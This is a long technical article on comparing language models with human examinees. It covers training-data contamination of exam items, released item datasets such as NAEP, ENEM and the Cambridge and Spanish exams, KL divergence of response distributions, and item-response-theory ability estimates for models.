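Developers train language models on very large amounts of text, much of it from the web, so contamination can happen by many routes. The examination body may post a question as a sample. A preparation company may sell questions to a customer who then uploads the file. Researchers may put a test set online with its answers. Candidates may discuss a question on the evening of the examination, long before any official release.

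*GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024) describes several of these routes. The Polish chamber of physicians published the 297 examinations on April 3, 2023. The training data for two of the three models tested ended in September 2021, so it could not have included the published files. The newest model's data ran to December 2023. The researchers still thought it unlikely that this model had learned the answers, because the files were in compressed archives and each key was a separate list of question numbers and letters. But they added that doctors might have debated particular questions and answers online before the official release, in slightly different words. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* relied on a similar safeguard by choosing a document whose answer key was a bare table at the back.

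Separating the answer key from the questions should make it harder for a model to learn the answers from that one document. But it doesn't affect other copies, and anyone who posts a worked solution to a past paper pairs the questions with their answers again.

Developers can search their training data for exam questions, which outsiders usually cannot do. OpenAI did this for the examinations in its GPT-4 report. It removed spaces and symbols from both the questions and the training data, then searched the training data for three random 50-character strings from each question. If any of them appeared, it counted the question as contaminated. It then recalculated each score without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

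This method finds exact copies well. Suppose a web page quotes an unbroken half of an 800-character question. A random 50-character stretch of the question has a 47 percent chance of falling entirely within the quoted half, and at least one of three such stretches will do so about 85 percent of the time. But if a candidate rewrites the question from memory and changes at least one character in every stretch of 50, or roughly every ten words, the search will always miss it, even if the facts, options and correct answer are all there. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences can hide a match, and remembered questions, which examination bodies worry about most, are full of them.

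The method can also raise false alarms, because OpenAI searched for the question or its context but not the answer. It flagged 92 percent of the questions in an English literature examination, perhaps because such questions quote well-known passages that are widely available online.

OpenAI found no matches in its training data for the bar examination questions it used. It did find matches for 39 percent of the questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. It also found them for 19 percent, or about 200, of the 1,080 practice questions for doctors in the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program. OpenAI took its test material from public past papers and from study books it had bought, so charging for questions does not seem to keep them out of training data.

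OpenAI concluded that the matches made little difference to GPT-4's scores, because removing the flagged questions lowered some scores and raised others. On the LSAT, GPT-4 answered 64 percent of the flagged questions correctly and 84 percent of the rest. The flagged questions were probably harder, since having seen a question is unlikely to make a model worse at it. This difference in difficulty could hide a real benefit from exposure. Knowing what share of human candidates answered each question correctly would help to separate the two effects, because researchers could then compare flagged and unflagged questions that people found equally hard.

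For the bar examination, Katz and colleagues asked OpenAI to check whether its model had seen the test, and they accepted its answer. They had little choice, but *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) notes that nobody else can verify the result.

Outsiders can instead compare the date an item was published with the date a model's training data ended. If the item was first made public later, the model cannot have learned it from the published version. Yaneva and colleagues made this argument for the USMLE sample items, which came out in 2022, after ChatGPT 3.5 was trained. They call it strong evidence that the model had not memorised the answers, and it is probably the best evidence an outsider could get. It is not quite proof, because all of those items had been used in live examinations, and candidates could have written about them before they were published. The argument also no longer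 applies once a newer model's training data extend past the publication date. A model that can search the web during the test can find the items regardless of its training data.

Owners of released items have begun to warn researchers against letting those items enter training data. On the page for *The Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023), Cambridge University Press & Assessment asks users to run only models on their own machines or commercial services that do not keep the data for training.

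### What comes with each substitute

Substitutes also differ in how much outsiders can learn about how people performed on them. Sample items and commercial practice items usually come with little more than an answer key. The NCBE's practice platform gives average results by legal subject, so Katz and colleagues could report that GPT-4 did better than human users on contracts and worse on torts, but they could not identify which questions people found hard.

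Retired items may come with more data. In 2024 the NBME released 667 of them from all three USMLE Steps for a competition in which teams tried to predict how difficult an item is and how long candidates spend on it. According to *Findings from the First Shared Task on Automated Prediction of Difficulty* (Yaneva, North and colleagues, 2024), the file gives each item's text, options, answer key, Step, average response time in seconds, and difficulty. Difficulty is the proportion of correct answers, linearly transformed so that higher values mean harder items. Users can therefore rank the items and compare the gaps between them, but they cannot recover the proportion of correct answers without the constants of the transformation. The file has no figures for individual distractors. It marks the items that came with a picture but leaves the pictures out, which matters more now that many models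 can read images. Researchers can request the data through a form on NBME's *BEA 2024 Shared Task Data* page, under terms that forbid passing them on.

The Cambridge dataset has more detail about wrong answers. Its 120 reading tasks range from intermediate to very advanced, and each has several four-option items. According to the dataset owner's page, 78 of the tasks come with facility and discrimination values for every option, though two research teams disagree about whether they received the discrimination values. The other 42 tasks come without option-level values.

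Some examination bodies routinely publish whole papers. Brazil's ENEM has 180 multiple-choice questions, and *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (2024) notes that all of them are published every year with the official key. Inep, the examination body, prints the paper in several colours, with the questions in different orders. The researchers used the orange version, made for candidates with impaired vision, because it describes every image in words. A model that reads only text can therefore take the whole examination using Inep's own descriptions. Inep's website also offered the 2025 paper in Braille and sign language, according to Itabira Online (2025). Spain's health ministry likewise publishes the papers and keys of its examinations for specialist training.

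The OECD has assessed AI on its survey of adult skills without running a model. It showed the survey's questions, most of which are secret, to computer scientists and asked them to judge whether current AI could answer each one. This keeps the questions away from AI companies. But the results are opinions, and no answer key can show whether a particular judgement was right. The judgements also go out of date as models improve, so the OECD has to convene experts again to renew them.

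The table sets these sources side by side. "Can be computed" means that an outsider can work out the figures from individual answers.

| Source | Item text | Response distributions | Item parameters | Individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE sample items | Open | No | No | No |
| NCBE practice examination | For sale | No, only averages by subject | No | No |
| 667 retired USMLE items | On request, without images | No, only rescaled facility | No | No |
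| NAEP released items | Open | Open for a subset | Open for a subset | No |
| Cambridge reading dataset | On registration | For 78 of 120 tasks | No | No |
| Spanish specialty examinations | Open | No | No | No |
| ENEM | Open | Can be computed | Open for many years | Open |
| PISA | Mostly secret | Can be computed | Can be computed | Open |
| OECD adult skills survey, with expert ratings | Mostly secret | Facility can be computed | Can be computed | Open |

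Outsiders can seldom get both the text of a question and individual test takers' answers to it. PISA and the adult skills survey release the answers but keep most of the questions secret. The American and British sources release questions with, at most, summaries of the answers. Either policy makes sense for an examination body. It can reuse questions it keeps secret, while releasing every candidate's answers takes work, and few outsiders had much use for them before researchers began comparing language models with human test takers.

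As a result, only the owners can make some comparisons. Yaneva and colleagues could check whether ChatGPT tended to fail the sample items that candidates had also found hard, because the NBME had kept the candidates' results. Other researchers with the same items and model could not have done so. NAEP and Cambridge allow this comparison for some of their items, but only with the average candidate or with groups for which they have published separate figures.

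### The Brazilian exception

ENEM is the only source in the table that offers everything. Inep used to publish individual answers without item parameters. *Brazilian National High School Examination* (2017), a study of the physics questions, reports that these answers usually came out two or three years after the examination. Inep has since released more data. *Leia Me Enem 2019*, the guide to that year's files, lists the papers, the keys, the candidates' scores and a separate spreadsheet of information on the items. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) used Inep's official discrimination, difficulty and guessing parameters for 1,031 items from 2017 to 2022.

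Even when the questions are public, a model does not take the same test that candidates sat. About 38 percent of those 1,031 items rely on a figure, table or photograph, and in mathematics the share is 62.5 percent. To suit models that cannot read images, Brant and colleagues used other AI systems to turn the visual material into text, then translated everything into English. They report that some numbers and symbols came out wrong, and they deliberately left minor errors in to imitate realistic use. The item parameters, however, describe how Brazilian teenagers did on the original Portuguese items with the pictures. If a model does unexpectedly badly on a converted item, the conversion may be the cause.

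Another difficulty is that Inep publishes the questions soon after the examination but the candidates' answers much later. The delay has shortened since 2017 but is still long by the standards of AI development. CMRI (2025) found the files for the 2023 examination on Inep's website, last updated on July 24, 2024, after corrections to the item data. By the time outsiders can compare a model with individual candidates, the questions have been public for months, and new models may have trained on them.

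Researchers can get around this by running existing models on each new ENEM paper in the days after it appears, saving the answers, and comparing them with the candidates' data once Inep releases it. The models could not have trained on the published paper, but they would also have to be prevented from searching the web during the test. This works only for models that exist when the paper comes out. A newer model would have to be tested on the next year's paper, and researchers would have to rely on its developers' statement of when its training data ended.

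## What does the share of people choosing each answer reveal about a model?

For some of their items, NAEP and Cambridge publish the share of people who chose each option. Researchers compare these shares with a language model's answers in two main ways. They check whether the model gives the correct option a higher probability on items that people found easy, or they measure how far the model's probabilities for all the options are from the published shares.

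A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. A researcher can prompt the model to answer with only a letter, read the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token, and rescale them to add up to 1. An option's position in the list affects its probability, so researchers often present each item several times with the options in different orders and average the results. Säuberli and colleagues used four orders, while Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2024) used ten in *Are You Doubtful?*

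### Comparing probabilities with facility

The simpler comparison uses only the correct option. For each item, the researcher records the probability the model gives that option and the share of people who chose it, then correlates the two across items. A high correlation means that the model tends to give the correct option a lower probability on items that fewer people answered correctly.

Correlation ignores the overall level of performance. Suppose that three items have facilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and a model gives their keys probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95. The correlation is exactly 1, although the model is almost always right and people are right 60 percent of the time. A high correlation is enough to rank new items by difficulty before pretesting them, but it does not show that the model performs like a person, and it leaves out the distractors.

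### Measuring the distance between two distributions

The second comparison covers every option. Its usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the share of people who chose an option and q is the model's probability for it, then

KL = Σ p ln(p / q)

with the sum running over all the options. The result is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence becomes especially large when a model gives a tiny probability to an option that many people chose.

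In an invented item whose correct answer is A, 60 percent of people choose A, 25 percent B, 10 percent C and 5 percent D. A confident model assigns a probability of 97 percent to A and 1 percent to each distractor. The four terms of the sum are −0.288, 0.805, 0.230 and 0.080, and they total 0.83 nats. The table shows three other sets of model probabilities for the same item.

| | A (key) | B | C | D | KL | Part from the key | Part from the distractors |
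|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | | | |
| Confident model | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Uniform guesser | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Softened model | 60% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Distractors reversed | 60% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |

By this measure, blind guessing is closer to the human answers than near-certainty about the correct one. (The direction of the comparison matters here. If p and q swap places in the formula, the confident model gets 0.39 and the guesser 0.41, which reverses their order.)

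The softened model is the confident model after temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1. A temperature T above 1 moves probability from likely options to unlikely ones, and a T of about 3.04 turns 97/1/1/1 into 60/13.3/13.3/13.3. The divergence drops from 0.83 to 0.08, even though the softened probabilities still contain no information about which distractor attracts people. Temperature scaling cannot add that information, because it never changes the order of the options and leaves equal probabilities equal.

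The last two columns show why the drop is so large. KL divergence splits exactly into two parts. The first measures how much the model and people differ in the split between the key and all the distractors together. The second measures how much they differ in the split among the distractors, weighted by the share of people who answered wrongly. Most of the confident model's 0.83 comes from the first part, which softening removes. The model in the bottom row gives the key the right probability, so it matches facility perfectly. But it reverses the popularity of the distractors, and its KL divergence is almost as large as the guesser's.

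### Eighteen models on released items

In 2023, Liusie and colleagues introduced the task of matching candidates' response distributions, using the Cambridge reading items. They used an older kind of model, trained on about 100,000 questions from English examinations for Chinese students. On the items for intermediate learners (level B1), the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 88 percent, while candidates answered correctly 59 percent of the time. The average KL divergence between the model's and the candidates' distributions was 5.04. It fell to 0.18 after the researchers applied temperature scaling and a second adjustment that moves probability towards the correct answer. They fitted both adjustments to the candidates' average results on the same items, and they note that the improved figure may therefore be an upper bound on performance.

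Säuberli and colleagues applied the idea to 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models came from four families (Llama 3, OLMo 2, Phi 3 and 4, and Qwen 2.5) and ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The 549 NAEP items covered reading (252), American history (204) and economics (93), and the 504 Cambridge items were all on reading. None of the models could read images, so the researchers used NAEP's text descriptions of pictures and dropped items that required seeing the picture.

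The larger models put almost all their probability on one option, like the confident model in the table. The researchers therefore fitted a temperature for each model, separately for each subject and grade in NAEP and each level in the Cambridge set. They fitted it to the same human response distributions they then used to judge the models, which they say makes their results a best case. Someone with a new item and no human answers would have to use a temperature fitted to other items, and the match would probably be worse.

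They compared the models with two baselines. One gave every option a probability of 25 percent. The other, called OracleBaseline, gave the key the same fitted probability on every item and divided the rest equally among the distractors. With KL divergence as defined above, the best fixed probability for the key is the average facility of the items, so the only item-specific information in OracleBaseline is which option is correct. Larger models came closer to the human distributions than smaller ones, but only a few very large models did significantly better than OracleBaseline, and only on the B1 items.

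Säuberli and colleagues conclude that the models are bad at predicting which distractors people choose. Their comparison does not quite prove this, because total KL divergence combines errors about the key with errors about the distractors. In the invented item, a model with perfect information about the distractors would have a KL divergence 0.08 nats lower than one that gives them equal probability. But giving the key 85 percent instead of 60 would add 0.18 nats. A model can therefore score worse than OracleBaseline even if it is fairly good at telling popular distractors from unpopular ones.

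A model's probability for the key correlated most strongly with facility on the B1 items. The correlations there ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across the models, which means the probability accounted for 10 to 31 percent of the variation in facility. In NAEP, most of the statistically significant correlations were in reading and eighth-grade history, and they varied considerably between grades. Neither model size nor family made a clear difference to the correlations. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, so averaging several of them would probably not help much.

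Results may have been better for reading because the answer is in the passage, whereas history and economics require a model to recall facts from its training. History and economics items also contain more pictures, which the models received only as descriptions. The study cannot separate these explanations. Säuberli and colleagues advise against using such models without further training to replace people in trials of new items. A correlation of this size can still be useful alongside other information. Zotos and colleagues found that adding models' probabilities to measures of an item's wording improved predictions of its difficulty.

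### Newer models on Spanish examinations

Stronger models have since made the comparison harder. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) used Spain's January 2026 examinations for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) on the 839 items that remained after they removed those annulled by the authorities. They used two prompts for each, one neutral and one that told the model to answer as an expert. Each of the 12 resulting configurations answered every item once.

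For each item, the researchers compared the proportion of the 12 configurations that answered correctly with the item's facility, which is the proportion of candidates who answered correctly. They did not use token probabilities. They could make this comparison for 828 items. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the items and ignores the size of the gaps between them.

| | Items compared | Average facility, people | Average correct, 12 configurations | Spearman correlation |
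|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 203 | 68% | 96% | 0.30 |
| Nursing | 210 | 62% | 93% | 0.38 |
| Psychology | 209 | 55% | 90% | 0.49 |
| Pharmacy | 206 | 66% | 95% | 0.38 |
| All four | 828 | 63% | 93% | 0.40 |

All 12 configurations correctly answered the same 668 of the 828 items (81 percent). The models' results can't show which of those items are harder, since they are the same for an item that 95 percent of people answered correctly as for one that 30 percent did. This alone would lower the correlation, even if people and models found the same items hard.

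García-Hidalgo and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much the models' high scores would lower the correlation between item difficulty for people and for models. They assumed that items have the same order of difficulty for both groups and that the models have the same advantage on every item, set to reproduce their real average score. The simulated correlation was about 0.63, well above the observed 0.40. The simulation also produced about 51 items that all 12 model configurations but fewer than half of the candidates answered correctly, compared with 147 in the real data. The models' high scores therefore explain only part of the mismatch, and some items that are hard for people seem to be easy for models for other reasons. One possible reason is recall of obscure facts, though the researchers did not test this.

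The researchers found no item that at least 80 percent of people but fewer than half of the configurations answered correctly. The simulation gave the same result, so the models' high scores alone explain it, and it is not evidence that models have no unusual weaknesses.

Some of the mismatch arose because people and models were not always given the same question. The models saw the pictures in the medical examination but not those in nursing and pharmacy, where they answered 71 percent of the picture items correctly, compared with 95 percent of the rest. Only 24 of these picture items had candidate data, so they cannot account for much of the overall result. The 12 configurations also came from only two companies. For the GPT configurations alone, the correlation was 0.31.

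High performance often hinders a model in estimating what students find hard, according to *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 20 models. Token probabilities can help, because a model's probability for the correct answer can vary between items even when it always answers correctly. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on retired USMLE items and on items from the American certification examination for physician assistants. For the best model on each measure, the probability of the correct answer correlated with difficulty at 0.33 on the USMLE items and 0.39 on the physician assistant items, ignoring the sign, compared with 0.27 on both sets for right and wrong answers alone.

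### Do models choose the same wrong answers?

Response distributions also show whether a model's mistakes resemble people's. In the invented item, 40 out of every 100 people answer wrongly, and 25 of those 40 choose B. A model whose wrong answers followed the human pattern would choose B in 62.5 percent of them, compared with 33 percent if it picked a distractor at random.

The Spanish study made this calculation for 672 wrong answers given by models. In 63.7 percent of them, the model chose the distractor most popular with candidates. The rate expected from the human shares was 64.9 percent, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The models' mistakes were therefore far from random and fell on the most popular distractor about as often as people's did.

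That margin of error is probably too narrow, because the 672 answers came from only about 160 items. Ten items that all 12 configurations missed account for 120 of those answers. García-Hidalgo and colleagues also warn that the result does not establish shared misconceptions. A distractor may attract both people and models simply because it is closest in meaning to the key. A few of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the examination. When the researchers had another model classify 253 of the wrong answers, it attributed 12 to a flawed item or key, although no clinician checked its labels.

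Weaker models make more mistakes, so they provide more evidence of whether models make the same mistakes as students. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) tested models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 3,202 questions in six subjects, each answered by at least 50 students. When a model was wrong, it chose the wrong answer most popular with students 49 to 59 percent of the time. Even the smallest model did so in 52 percent of its 1,781 wrong answers.

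Liu and colleagues also compared the models' probabilities for the distractors alone with the students' choices. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.37 when they used the probabilities of the answer letters. When they instead gave the model only the question and calculated the probability of each option's wording, the correlations fell to between 0.13 and 0.18. The correlation therefore depends on how a researcher extracts the probabilities, as well as on the model.

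*LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled the answers of 42 models, each with four prompts, on 502 of the Cambridge items. The models and the candidates chose the same distractor most often on 53.9 percent of the items, compared with 34.9 percent by chance. The correlation between the models' and candidates' choices of distractors was 0.32.

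Together, these results suggest that models have some information about which distractors attract people, and that Säuberli and colleagues' comparison with OracleBaseline understates how much. The information is modest, though, and a popular distractor usually does not mislead a strong model. In the Spanish examinations, the most common answer among candidates was wrong on 147 items. On average, candidates answered 24 percent of these items correctly, and the models answered 80 percent correctly.

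### One model and a group of people

Very different groups can produce the same response distribution. In the invented item, 60 people in every hundred may be sure of A, 25 sure of B, 10 sure of C and 5 sure of D. The published shares would be the same if all hundred were equally unsure, each with a 60 percent chance of choosing A, 25 percent B, 10 percent C and 5 percent D.

Holland (1990) discusses a similar choice in item response theory. A probability can describe one person whose answer could vary (the "stochastic subject" interpretation) or the answer of a person picked at random from a group (the random sampling interpretation). A model's probabilities can also be interpreted in two ways. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, a 2024 paper on language technology, distinguishes probabilities that express confidence in a prediction from those that represent how often people give each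 answer. Liusie and colleagues note that model probabilities are normally interpreted as confidence, but treat them as shares of a population for their own task.

The meaning of a KL divergence depends on how sure each test taker is. Suppose 100 people split 60/25/10/5 across answers A to D, and a model gives A 97 percent. If everyone is sure of their answer, the model resembles each of the 60 people who chose A, and its divergence of 0.83 mostly reflects the difference between one test taker and a whole group. If everyone is unsure, the model resembles none of them. A model that matches the 60/25/10/5 split exactly has a divergence of 0 in both cases, but if everyone is sure, it doesn't resemble any individual test taker.

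Säuberli and colleagues treat a model as a sample of test takers when they correlate its probabilities with facility. In a separate analysis based on NAEP's item parameters, they treat it as one average test taker.

Real groups seem to lie between the two extremes. *Repeat Testing Effects on Credentialing Exams*, a 2015 study of people who retook an examination, found that they chose the same wrong option again in 68 percent of cases where they had first answered wrongly. If everyone answering the invented item were equally unsure and answered afresh, only 19 percent of those who were wrong at first would repeat their choice. Many wrong answers therefore seem to reflect settled beliefs, although some people may have remembered their earlier answer. A published response distribution cannot show where a particular item lies between the extremes, because that requires repeated answers from the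 same people.

Scoring rules also affect who appears in the distribution. The Spanish examinations give three points for a correct answer and deduct one for a wrong answer, so a blind guess among four options gains nothing on average. Unsure candidates may leave the item blank, and García-Hidalgo and colleagues calculated facility only among those who answered. In the three examinations where they could check, counting blanks as wrong hardly changed the correlation (0.360 instead of 0.357). The treatment of blanks could matter more for KL divergence, which depends on the exact shares.

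### Models that reason first or hide their probabilities

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the first token no longer contains the answer. Xiong and colleagues let such models write up to 512 tokens, told them to finish with "Answer:" and a letter, and read the probabilities of the option letters at that point. By then, the reasoning has usually pointed to one option, so that option's letter has a probability close to 1. On another attempt, the model might reason differently and end with a different letter. The model's overall probability for an option is an average over all the reasoning it could have produced. Researchers can't calculate this average directly, but they can estimate it by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often it gives each answer.

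Researchers also have to count answers when a company does not reveal token probabilities. Counting works reasonably well for the key but poorly for rare distractors. A model with a 97 percent chance of choosing the key has a 54 percent chance of choosing it in all 20 of 20 attempts, leaving the researcher with no information about the distractors. Even 100 attempts would produce only about three wrong answers.

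An option that never appears in the model's answers is also a problem for KL divergence, which becomes infinite if people chose an option to which the model gives zero probability. Temperature scaling cannot fix this, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. The usual fix is to add a small number to every count, but the result can depend heavily on the number chosen. If a model answers the invented item correctly 20 times out of 20, adding 1 to each count gives a divergence of 0.32, while adding 0.1 gives 1.10. Total variation, which Liusie and colleagues also used, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. It avoids the problem, and here it would be 0.40 with no added number.

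Some models give nearly the same answer each time they are asked a question. *The answer may vary* (Buhl, 2025) put 60 anaesthesiology items to five models 100 times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 answered consistently, while the other three varied. Responses from three of the five correlated weakly with the items' difficulty for clinical fellows (0.28 to 0.29), and those from the two highest-scoring models did not correlate with it. *Plausible but Not Valid*, a 2026 audit of 31 models, reports a similar lack of variety in opinion surveys, where almost every model gave 20 nearly identical answers when playing the same respondent.

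Raising the temperature setting while the model writes makes its answers more varied. Unlike temperature scaling, this affects every word of the reasoning and may introduce mistakes. Using several models, as the Spanish study did, also produces variety, but the result describes that particular collection of models.

Another option is to ask the model how sure it is. In the Spanish study, models rated their certainty from 1 to 100, averaging 94 on items where candidates largely agreed on an answer and 87 where their answers were widely spread. Across all items, the correlation between stated certainty and the spread of human answers was −0.30, so the models tended to be slightly less certain where people disagreed.

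A researcher can also ask the model to predict the human results. *When Synthetic Users Fail*, a 2026 benchmark, found that in opinion surveys, models came much closer to the human shares when asked for the whole distribution than when asked for single answers. Results for examination items are mixed. *Take Out Your Calculators*, a 2026 study of NAEP mathematics items, asked GPT-4o what percentage of students would answer correctly, and its predictions correlated with the real figures at only 0.01 to 0.15. Xiong and colleagues asked the newer Claude Opus 5 to rate the difficulty of medical items, and the correlations reached 0.44 on the USMLE items and 0.49 on those for physician assistants. These questions test how well a model predicts other people's performance, so a model could predict every response distribution perfectly and still answer every item correctly itself.

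## What do published item parameters reveal about a model?

A response distribution describes how one group of people answered an item, while the item's parameters a, b and c together give the chance of a correct answer at every level of ability. An outsider with the text and parameters of some released items can therefore estimate a model's position on the human ability scale from its right and wrong answers alone. This works even for commercial models whose providers don't disclose token probabilities.

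### Estimating a model's ability

The method reverses calibration by holding the item parameters at their published values and estimating only the model's ability, θ. For any θ, the formula gives the probability of each of the model's answers. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, and the estimate is the θ that maximizes it.

The Rasch model is the simplest case. It gives every item the same discrimination (a = 1) and allows no guessing (c = 0). Suppose that a language model answers 30 of 40 such items correctly and that every item has difficulty 0. The chance of a correct answer is then 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)), and the likelihood is largest when this equals the observed 75 percent:

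θ = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

The estimate's precision depends on the information from the items. Each item contributes P(1 − P), or 0.1875 here, so 40 contribute 7.5. The standard error is 1 / √7.5, or about 0.37, and a 95 percent interval runs from 0.38 to 1.81. If human ability is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the estimate is at the 86th percentile and the interval runs from about the 65th to the 96th. Forty items can therefore show that this model is better than the average person, but they can't show precisely how much better.

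Giving the model the same 40 items again would not narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes mostly from the choice of items. The calculation also assumes local independence, which NCES defines as a person's answers depending only on their knowledge in the area tested. Reading items often share a passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get every item on it wrong, so 40 such items provide less information than the formula assumes.

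In the Rasch model, an AI model's estimated ability depends only on how many items it answers correctly. A textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab derives this property, called sufficiency. In the three-parameter model, the estimate also depends on which items the AI model answers correctly. NCES's *IRT parameters for the economic and technological changes*, a table for one part of the 2010 grade 4 history assessment, lists 13 multiple-choice items. If two AI models each answered 10 of them correctly, but one missed the three hardest and the other missed the three easiest, the first would have an estimated ability of 0.98, at the 84th percentile, and the second 1.47, at the 93rd.

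The second model scores higher because the three easiest items have low discrimination (0.37 to 0.70), so missing them lowers the score only slightly. The three hardest have discriminations of 0.95 to 1.07, so correct answers to them count for more. The gap is well within the margin of error, with standard errors of about 0.5 and 0.6. But it is odd that a model scores higher for failing the easy questions, and the ability estimate does not show that it failed them.

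### A comparison with 56 school populations

*PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations* (Fang, Oberski and Nguyen, 2025) applied this method to TIMSS, an international survey of pupils' mathematics and science. The study used 88 released items from the 2011 eighth-grade mathematics test, with their official parameters. Multiple-choice items, of which there were 48, and open-ended items, which made up the rest, need slightly different formulas. The study compared GPT-4 with Vision, Gemini-Pro-Vision and two Qwen models, all since superseded, with pupils in 56 countries and regions.

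GPT-4 ranked first, ahead of South Korea, by both percentage of correct answers and estimated ability. Its lead over the Korean average was statistically significant for percentages (p < 0.01) but not for ability (p = 0.24). Fang and colleagues reject "super-human performance" based on the ability analysis.

That conclusion is too strong, since a non-significant difference does not show that two abilities are equal. The method of combining results may also have lowered GPT-4's estimate. The researchers ran each model with 11 versions of the prompt and gave more weight to the more precise estimates. Estimates become less precise as ability rises above the difficulty of the items, so GPT-4's best runs probably counted least. Both comparisons are with the average pupil in each place, so a model could be far above the Korean average and still below many Korean pupils.

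### When every answer is right

The method fails when a model makes no mistakes. Suppose a model correctly answers 20 Rasch items, all of difficulty 0. The likelihood is P²⁰, which keeps rising as θ rises, so no finite θ maximizes it.

The result still gives a lower bound on the model's ability. Someone with less than a 0.861 chance of success on each item would get all 20 right less than 5 percent of the time. A chance of 0.861 corresponds to an ability of about 1.82, or the 97th percentile, so that is the model's 95 percent lower bound. The same answers are also consistent with an ability of 2, 4 or 10. If people who didn't know an answer could guess it correctly a quarter of the time, the bound would fall to 1.48.

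Real items can be even less informative. For the 13 grade 4 history items above, a perfect score gives a lower bound of only 1.14, or the 87th percentile, so it doesn't establish that a model would rank in the top tenth of American fourth-graders.

This now affects most comparisons with strong models. Most items in the Spanish specialty examinations did not distinguish between the 12 model configurations, and newer models are stronger still. If a model makes only a few mistakes, its ability estimate is finite but imprecise. The table shows how many Rasch items of difficulty 0 are needed to estimate different abilities as precisely as in the first example.

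| Ability | Expected correct answers | Items needed for a standard error of 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 75% | 40 |
| 2 | 88% | about 71 |
| 3 | 95% | about 166 |
| 4 | 98% | about 425 |

If the items' difficulty matched the model's ability, 30 items would be enough at any ability level. Examination bodies have little reason to write items hard enough to match a very able model, because almost every candidate would get them wrong. About 30% of candidates answer a Rasch item of difficulty 1 correctly, which is roughly the point at which the USMLE's pretest rule excluded items for being too hard. NCES's *NAEP Assessment IRT Parameters* gives −3 to 3 as the typical range for the difficulty parameter, b.

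The simplest way to deal with perfect scores is to leave them out, but this can remove the strongest models from the comparison. Another way is to assume that abilities follow a bell curve and choose the most probable ability given the curve and the answers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated abilities this way for 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. This method gives an ability of 2.13 in the example with 20 correct answers, and 2.65 for 40 correct answers out of 40. The estimate therefore depends on the length of the test and the assumed curve, and if that curve describes people, there is no good reason to expect a model's ability to follow it.

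When a model's token probabilities are available, a researcher can use the probability of the correct option instead of a right-or-wrong score. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, developed a method that accepts both kinds of data. A model that assigns 97 percent probability to every correct option on items of difficulty 0 would get a finite ability of 3.48. But this approach treats the model's confidence as its chance of being right. When Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models on a large multiple-choice benchmark, the abilities estimated from probabilities differed systematically from those estimated from generated answers. The two kinds of data also came from different test procedures, which may account for some of the difference.

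In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use no human difficulty statistics. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, and had a language model rate more than 16,000 questions on them. The scales have no upper limit, and a rating does not change when stronger models appear. However, a model's ability score on these scales does not give a human percentile. If a model answers every question correctly, researchers still need harder questions to measure its ability, whichever scale they use.

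### Do the errors fall where people's would?

An ability estimate assumes that a model finds the same items hard as people do. Person-fit statistics test this by checking whether one test taker's pattern of right and wrong answers is plausible at the estimated ability. One of the most popular is l_z:

l_z = (l − E) / S

Here l is the log-likelihood of the model's answers. E and S are the mean and standard deviation of l among people of the same ability, and a researcher can calculate both from the item parameters. A strongly negative l_z means that the model's pattern of answers is less likely than expected for a person of that ability.

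Suppose a test has 20 Rasch items of difficulty −1 and 20 of difficulty 1. Two models each answer 30 correctly, so both get an ability estimate of 1.35. A person with that ability would, on average, answer about 18 of the easy items and 12 of the hard ones correctly.

| | Easy items correct | Hard items correct | l_z | Ability from easy items only | Ability from hard items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
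| Model 1 | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 | −0.17 | 1.20 | 1.41 |
| Model 2 | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 | −2.13 | 0.10 | 2.10 |

The last two columns show why an ability score means less when the fit is poor. Model 1's estimated ability is similar on both halves of the test, so its overall score of 1.35 should predict its results on other items fairly well. Model 2 would be at the 54th percentile on a test of easy items and at the 98th on a test of hard ones. Its overall score is an average that depends on the mix of easy and hard items, so a different examination in the same subject might give a very different result.

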